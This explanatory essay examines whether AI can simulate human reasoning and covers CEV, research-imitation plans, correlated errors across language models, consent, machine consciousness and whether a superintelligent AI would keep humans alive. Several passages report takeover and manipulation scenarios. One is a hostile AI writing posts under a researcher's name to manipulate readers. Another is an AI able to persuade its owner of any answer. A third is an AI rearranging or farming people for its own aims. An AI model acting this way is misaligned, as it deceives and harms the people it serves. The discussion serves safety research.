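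The part of a person's behavior that can't be compressed may hardly matter for prediction. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on 90% of mornings and tea on the others, with no pattern to the tea days. Even with the best possible compression, an exact record of 1,000 mornings takes about 469 bits on average, and a record of 2,000 takes about 938. Yet the one-word forecast "coffee" is right on 90% of mornings, however long the record grows.

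The length of a description and the time a calculation takes are also separate problems, although *AI Needs Us?* treats them as one. A billion digits of pi have a short description, because a very short program can print them, but they take many steps to produce. A list of a billion coin tosses has no short description, but a computer that has stored it can read out any toss immediately. High Kolmogorov complexity would mean that an exact model of a person needs a lot of memory, but it wouldn't prevent a computer from storing that model and running it quickly.

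The essay's best reply is that approximate models can miss rare events with large consequences, such as an invention or a sudden cultural change. Models of individuals can miss them too. If the woman quits her job on one of her tea mornings, a record of correct coffee forecasts doesn't help an employer who wanted to know when she would leave. But the employer doesn't need an exact description of her life. A forecast that about one in five people in her position leave each year would be enough to start training a replacement, even if it couldn't predict the day.

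## Simulated thought in place of independent human thought

Most of these limits don't rule out models that reproduce human reasoning roughly but usefully. Several researchers have proposed using such models to simulate deliberation, so that real people don't have to think a question through themselves. For example, a parliament could find out what its citizens would conclude about embryo research after a year of study, without the citizens having to do the study. Most of the proposals concern larger questions, such as what a very powerful AI should do with its power.

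### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", or what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, or what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together for longer. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

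Yudkowsky expected three difficulties with a person's future wishes. They may be unpredictable, as when there is a 30% chance that somebody will want a banana tomorrow. They may contradict each other, as when he wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. They may be so far from his present views that nobody could explain them to him. If the wishes became too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would have to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. It would also need much stronger agreement to do something than to prevent something. If our distant descendants would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI would have good reason to stop people destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to make everybody eat more of them.

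Yudkowsky left open how an AI would calculate any of this. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, tried to be more exact. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to disaster, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control one. His related design in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* relies on a program that predicts a person's answers extremely well.

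In this design, a person has a few days to work on a question. He can read, run experiments and talk to friends. He can also ask an oracle any related question, and it immediately gives the answer he would have reached if he had started with that question and had the same help. To find out whether White can win a game of chess, he would ask the oracle about each position that White's next move could produce. The answers for those positions would depend on the positions after them, and so on until checkmate.

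The oracle is the prediction program, which answers 99% of questions by predicting what the person would have concluded. The person works out the other 1% himself, and his answers go into the records the program learns from. If the program predicts perfectly, its answers match the ones he reaches with its help, so further reflection would not change them. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such set of answers exists, as it did for the traffic forecasts.

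A stable set of answers can still be a bad one. The Arbital page describes an answer that spreads like a virus because anyone who reads it repeats it as the answer to their own question. The page also asks whether a four-year-old could reach sensible views on economics by this method. A four-year-old probably could not, and adults may do no better with harder questions. Christiano replies that adults, unlike small children, know to ask how they should approach a problem.

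His first version also had a flaw, because it tested the program on random questions. Nearly all random strings of text are meaningless, so a program could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every real question. In the revised version, the program draws its test questions from the kind it has to answer.

### Imitating researchers

A narrower proposal is to have AI imitate alignment researchers and let the imitations solve the alignment problem. That problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this proposal easily the best of the "dumb" ideas in his field. The imitations should do at least as well as the researchers would have, and could work faster.

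Wentworth objects that predicting a researcher's text is very different from emulating the researcher. An emulation of the researcher's brain could spend decades in a quiet simulated office and have new ideas. A language model asked for one of his posts from 2050 estimates what a text with that name and date would probably contain. If the model stays close to what he has already written, the post won't help anyone. If it reasons well about the future and predicts that a hostile AI will have taken over by 2050, the most probable text is one the AI wrote under his name, perhaps to manipulate the reader. A prompt can't place him in a safer world, because it only selects among texts to which the model assigns a high probability in this one.

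Wentworth measures the problem in bits, each representing a halving of probability. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity avoiding a takeover, restricting its predictions to the futures where that happens takes five bits (2⁵ = 32). If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20 bits, and many of the remaining futures are strange. For example, an asteroid or a nuclear war might have prevented both the takeover and any further blog posts. The method therefore works best when researchers are already close to a solution. Wentworth would still use it in an emergency, starting with posts from the very near future.

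One reply to Wentworth proposes simulating the same short period repeatedly. The imitated researcher would wake up on the same date each time, with notes on all his earlier work but no memory of it. He would never reach 2050, and the program could occasionally check its predictions against the real researcher. This removes much of the danger from future AI, but a researcher who has to relearn his own work from notes each time may not develop ideas as he would over an ordinary career. Another reply points out that the predictions would change the future they describe. Wentworth agreed and said he had deliberately left that complication out.

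AI has since solved famous mathematical problems without imitating any particular mathematician, so imitation may not be necessary for good research. Its main appeal was safety, because an accurate imitation of a well-meaning person would also mean well. But one contributor to the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people are not safe in extreme circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. Working for a simulated century on a question that decides humanity's future would be among the most extreme circumstances.

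### Simulating many civilisations

The computer engineer Wei Dai, whose subjects include cryptography, decision theory and AI safety according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, has long worried that AI will become powerful before it is any good at philosophy. In 2026, he suggested a plan for someone with enormous computing power but poor philosophical judgement, whose AI is no wiser or could talk its owner into anything. The owner would have the AI simulate a wide range of civilisations, so that they didn't all make the same mistakes, and study their conclusions.

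Dai would have simple programs survey the civilisations before anyone read their arguments, since a persuasive bad argument could do harm. The programs would count how many civilisations believed they had solved ethics and how many groups their answers fell into, and check whether certain kinds of civilisation favoured certain answers. The owner would use these statistics to decide which arguments were safe and interesting enough to read.

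Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objected that an AI trusted to pick out good reasoning from thousands of civilisations could also be trusted to do the reasoning. Its owner could just tell it to do ten thousand years of philosophy, using only methods he would accept. Kokotajlo mentioned the older plan of asking the AI what its owner would conclude with more time and intelligence. Dai answered that the owner might be too biased to be a good starting point. He wanted statistics about the simulations rather than a selection of their best arguments.

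Counting requires less trust than selecting, but somebody still has to decide which arguments belong in the same group and design the civilisations. An AI with a blind spot about ethics could accidentally build it into every civilisation, and the count would then show strong agreement on a mistaken view.

Another participant doubted that anyone wise enough to distrust their own philosophy would need this kind of help. Dai replied that even very competent civilisations would want an additional check. He thought running thousands or millions of simulations would use few resources compared with those of a whole universe, which a philosophical error could waste.

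### When a thousand thinkers count as five

Agreement among many thinkers is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a group, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for language models. Each of n thinkers answers correctly with probability p. If their errors are independent, the share of the group that is right varies from question to question with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is tiny for a large group. If the correlation between any two thinkers' errors is r, the variance is larger:

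p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A group of m independent thinkers would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent thinkers that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 simulated thinkers whose errors correlate at 0.2, this is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five.

| Number of thinkers | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
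|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| As many as you like | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The limit is 1/r, so a group with r = 0.2 is never equivalent to more than five independent thinkers, no matter how much computing power goes into adding members. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares such a group to an echo chamber.

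Correlation between thinkers' answers can make a majority vote much less accurate. If each thinker is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,000 independent thinkers is almost never wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, the majority is right only about 68% of the time, according to an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Its accuracy can be even lower, depending on where the correlation comes from. If each thinker copies the same textbook on a random 45% of questions, and the textbook is also right 60% of the time, the correlation is again 0.2 (0.45²). When the textbook is wrong, only about 330 of the 1,000 thinkers are right, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as a single thinker.

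### How often models share errors

Current models make the same errors far more often than independent advisers should. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, which by the formula means an average correlation of roughly 0.44.

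*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations exaggerate how alike the models' mistakes are, because some of the shared error is bad luck rather than misjudgement. If three good forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, each is 70 points too low, though none necessarily reasoned badly.

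*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem in its estimate that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. The estimate is based on a correlation of about 0.52 between the models' answers, but accurate models also agree because they are right.

The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions, where models can choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one could produce this gap even without shared errors, but the gap and the 87% figure together suggest that polling more models would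 not help much.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors were more alike when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. Even after accounting for this, pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, presumably because they get the easy questions right and fail on the ones that mislead everybody. Giving a model a new name and biography in its prompt doesn't make it independent either, as the Columbia study's overly similar digital twins showed.

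People's errors are correlated too, especially when they share teachers and sources. Mathematicians shared a mistaken belief in the Jacobian conjecture for decades. If nine economists from the same department made errors that correlated at 0.44, they would be worth no more than the nine models. It isn't clear whether their errors would correlate less than that. The fair test is to give people and models the same questions and calculate both correlations in the same way. Questions with a tempting wrong answer probably raise both.

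The stronger reason to expect more independence from people is that their circumstances differ so much. A committee can invite a farmer, a nurse and a historian from three countries, and each will have evidence the others have never seen and can collect more. A handful of companies train the leading models on much of the same text, so someone who wants a model trained on different text has few options.

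This problem affects poor simulations more than good ones. A faithful simulation of 1,000 different people would keep their differences and be as useful as asking them. Shared errors also matter less when somebody can recognise the right answer. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable way to identify correct answers would have been very valuable. A computer could check the proof of the Navier–Stokes result by OpenAI's agents. Nobody has an equivalent check for the ethical questions that Dai wants to put to simulated civilisations, so independence matters a great deal for his plan.

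### Consent and authority

Even a simulation that always reached the same conclusion as the real person couldn't do some things for her. A hospital can't put the friend with two job offers on its payroll just because a model shows that she would accept. She has to accept the job herself, because a prediction doesn't give her duties or give the hospital a right to expect her on Monday.

Medicine is a partial exception. When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives try to work out what she would have wanted, and a good model of her might do this better than they can. But they guess only because they can't ask her, and they have to ask her once she is awake and able to decide.

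Yudkowsky puts a similar limit on people who act for each other, even though he wants an AI to extrapolate human wishes. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky sets this limit because he thinks people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of running one another's lives. He thinks a powerful AI needs different rules. In his view, an AI that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it because Fred angrily insisted would have done something close to murder.

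A perfect simulator would address the first of Yudkowsky's reasons but not the second. Whoever controlled it could still claim that the public's considered judgement matched their own. Citizens would find this hard to dispute, because a citizen can check what she would conclude after a year of study only by studying for a year. One compromise, suggested by Christiano's 1%, is to have a random sample of real people do the studying, so that the public can compare their conclusions with the simulated ones.

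Some decisions also have no single outcome for a simulator to predict. If the friend would take the hospital job in seven reruns out of ten, a perfect model can predict those odds, but not which job she "would" choose. Someone who accepted the hospital job on her behalf would be overruling her in the other three. Under Yudkowsky's plan, when humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

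People often hand over decisions. They let a pension fund invest their savings and a husband order dinner, and they might reasonably let a good model of themselves deal with most of their post. This is acceptable because they agreed to it and can stop it. People can keep authority over their own lives without doing all the thinking themselves, but only if they can take a decision back.

### Understanding that people hold themselves

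A simulation can also deliver a correct conclusion that nobody understands. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real aim of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. If AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake, a solution may no longer show that understanding has advanced.

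The signatories regard this as a test case for other intellectual work, where years of training have produced both finished work and people who can ask new questions. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that it isn't enough for mathematicians to supply answers without explanations, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know. The same would apply to a government that received a simulated public's verdict on embryo research. If a new technique came along that the verdict hadn't covered, ministers who had never followed the reasoning wouldn't know whether the verdict still applied or what to ask next.

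The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that mathematicians don't all have the same aim. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

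Gowers's own story nevertheless supports the medallists on one point. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have gaps of 12, 18 and 24, which are themselves always 6 apart. He found that repeating this process with any power eventually gives a constant. He didn't prove the theorem, but when a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better for having found the pattern himself. A simulated eleven-year-old could have found the pattern in his place, but Gowers would not have learned anything from it.

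Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, as they did with that proof.

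Nguyen may be right about mathematics, where interpreters can check each step. Ethical and political conclusions are harder to pass on this way. An AI could teach people the reasoning behind a simulated verdict, but Kokotajlo describes an AI that could convince its owner of several incompatible answers while saying only things it believed. If people would have found the lessons for other answers equally convincing, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. If they worked on the question independently first, they would have something to compare the lesson with.

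How much this matters depends on the question. Patients don't need to understand how a vaccine works to benefit from it. But someone who wants to know how to be a good parent gets much less than she wanted from a correct list of instructions that makes no sense to her.

### Whether a simulated thinker thinks

This report has so far treated simulated people as tools. But if a faithful simulation has thoughts and feelings of its own, it is another person, and using it needs a justification that using a calculator doesn't.

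In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching characters by their shapes, and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so in Searle's view it doesn't understand them either.

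The most common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, much as one neuron is only part of a brain, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that a man who worked through billions of memorised rules might be running a second mind whose thoughts he couldn't report, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about somebody so unlike any real person.

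Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to whole brain emulation. He thought it would still lack whatever brains physically do to produce thought, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet. His critics point out that a computer simulating addition really does add, so the disagreement is about whether a computer simulating thought would really think.

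David Chalmers, another philosopher, offers an argument for the second view. Suppose surgeons replace the friend's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. She would keep saying that her coffee smelled wonderful, because the signals that control her speech would be the same. Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience could fade during the operation while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Someone who agrees with Searle can insist that it would fade. Listening to her couldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect her to say the same things.

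Both sides could accept that a language model that predicts one of someone's survey answers is a much weaker candidate for being a person than a working copy of their brain. But more faithful simulations would make the proposals for simulated deliberation more promising and also strengthen the case for treating the simulations as people. *AI Needs Us?* quotes a novel by Iain M. Banks in which some forecasts require simulated people so realistic that they must also hope and suffer, and switching them off afterwards amounts to genocide. The essay connects this with Nick Bostrom's idea of "mind crime", or wrongs done to minds inside a computer.

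If Banks is right, running Dai's millions of civilisations would cause real suffering. A realistic civilisation has wars, famines and illness, and its inhabitants would live through them so that someone else could tally their opinions about ethics. Wentworth's quiet office would confine a simulated researcher to one task for decades, and the version that repeats the same day would also erase his memory every night. The real researcher's permission wouldn't be enough to justify this. He can agree to have his brain scanned, but the copy would have to live in the office and might want to leave.

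Designers could reduce the risk by using the crudest model that answers the question, or by predicting conclusions without simulating the people who reach them. Both options make it harder to tell whether the conclusions are right.

### Whether an AI would need people

*AI Needs Us?* also finds reason for hope in the difficulty of simulating people. It assumes that a superintelligent AI would want to learn as much as possible, and concludes that the AI would keep people alive to observe what it could not learn from any model.

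One objection is that the argument also applies to the digits of pi, which have to be calculated too. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible could take people apart to build bigger computers for calculating more digits. Being unpredictable doesn't make something valuable. The essay's answer is that an AI would prefer complex subjects such as humanity to simple ones such as pi. But an AI could also create things designed to be interesting, and there is no reason to expect people, who were not designed for that, to be the most interesting things possible.

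A more practical reply is that the AI would need real people to calibrate its simulations, but perhaps not many. The essay expresses doubt that the calibration would succeed, but even the attempt may not take a large population. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within about three percentage points, and the accuracy is almost the same for a population of eight billion as for one of ten million. To study rare events, such as inventions, the AI would need more people or more time, but it might still stop studying people once its simulations were accurate enough. It could also keep its subjects in something like a zoo, on a planet with a fake sky.

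Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could get some symmetry from keeping people, who have symmetrical bodies and make a lot of car wheels, but it could get more by rearranging the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that ranked people highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources.

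Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with chickens. People want eggs and have no better way of getting them, so they keep billions of chickens, but many live in terrible conditions, and farmers have bred some to grow so much breast meat that they can't walk. They apply the same reasoning to an AI that values truth, which is close to what the AI company xAI has said it wants to build. If such an AI used people as a source of truths, the most efficient arrangement would probably not involve the people alive today or let them live as they liked.

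The argument is weaker for an AI that specifically wants to know how free people live, because captive people can't show it. It would have to leave some people free, though not necessarily many, and only until it had learned enough. The argument also assumes an AI that can rearrange matter easily and pursues its aim as far as it can. A less capable AI might find people useful for a long time, as farmers find cows useful while beef is hard to make in a factory. In either case, people would be safe only as long as nothing replaced them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little for their own sake, and such care wouldn't depend on whether it could predict them.
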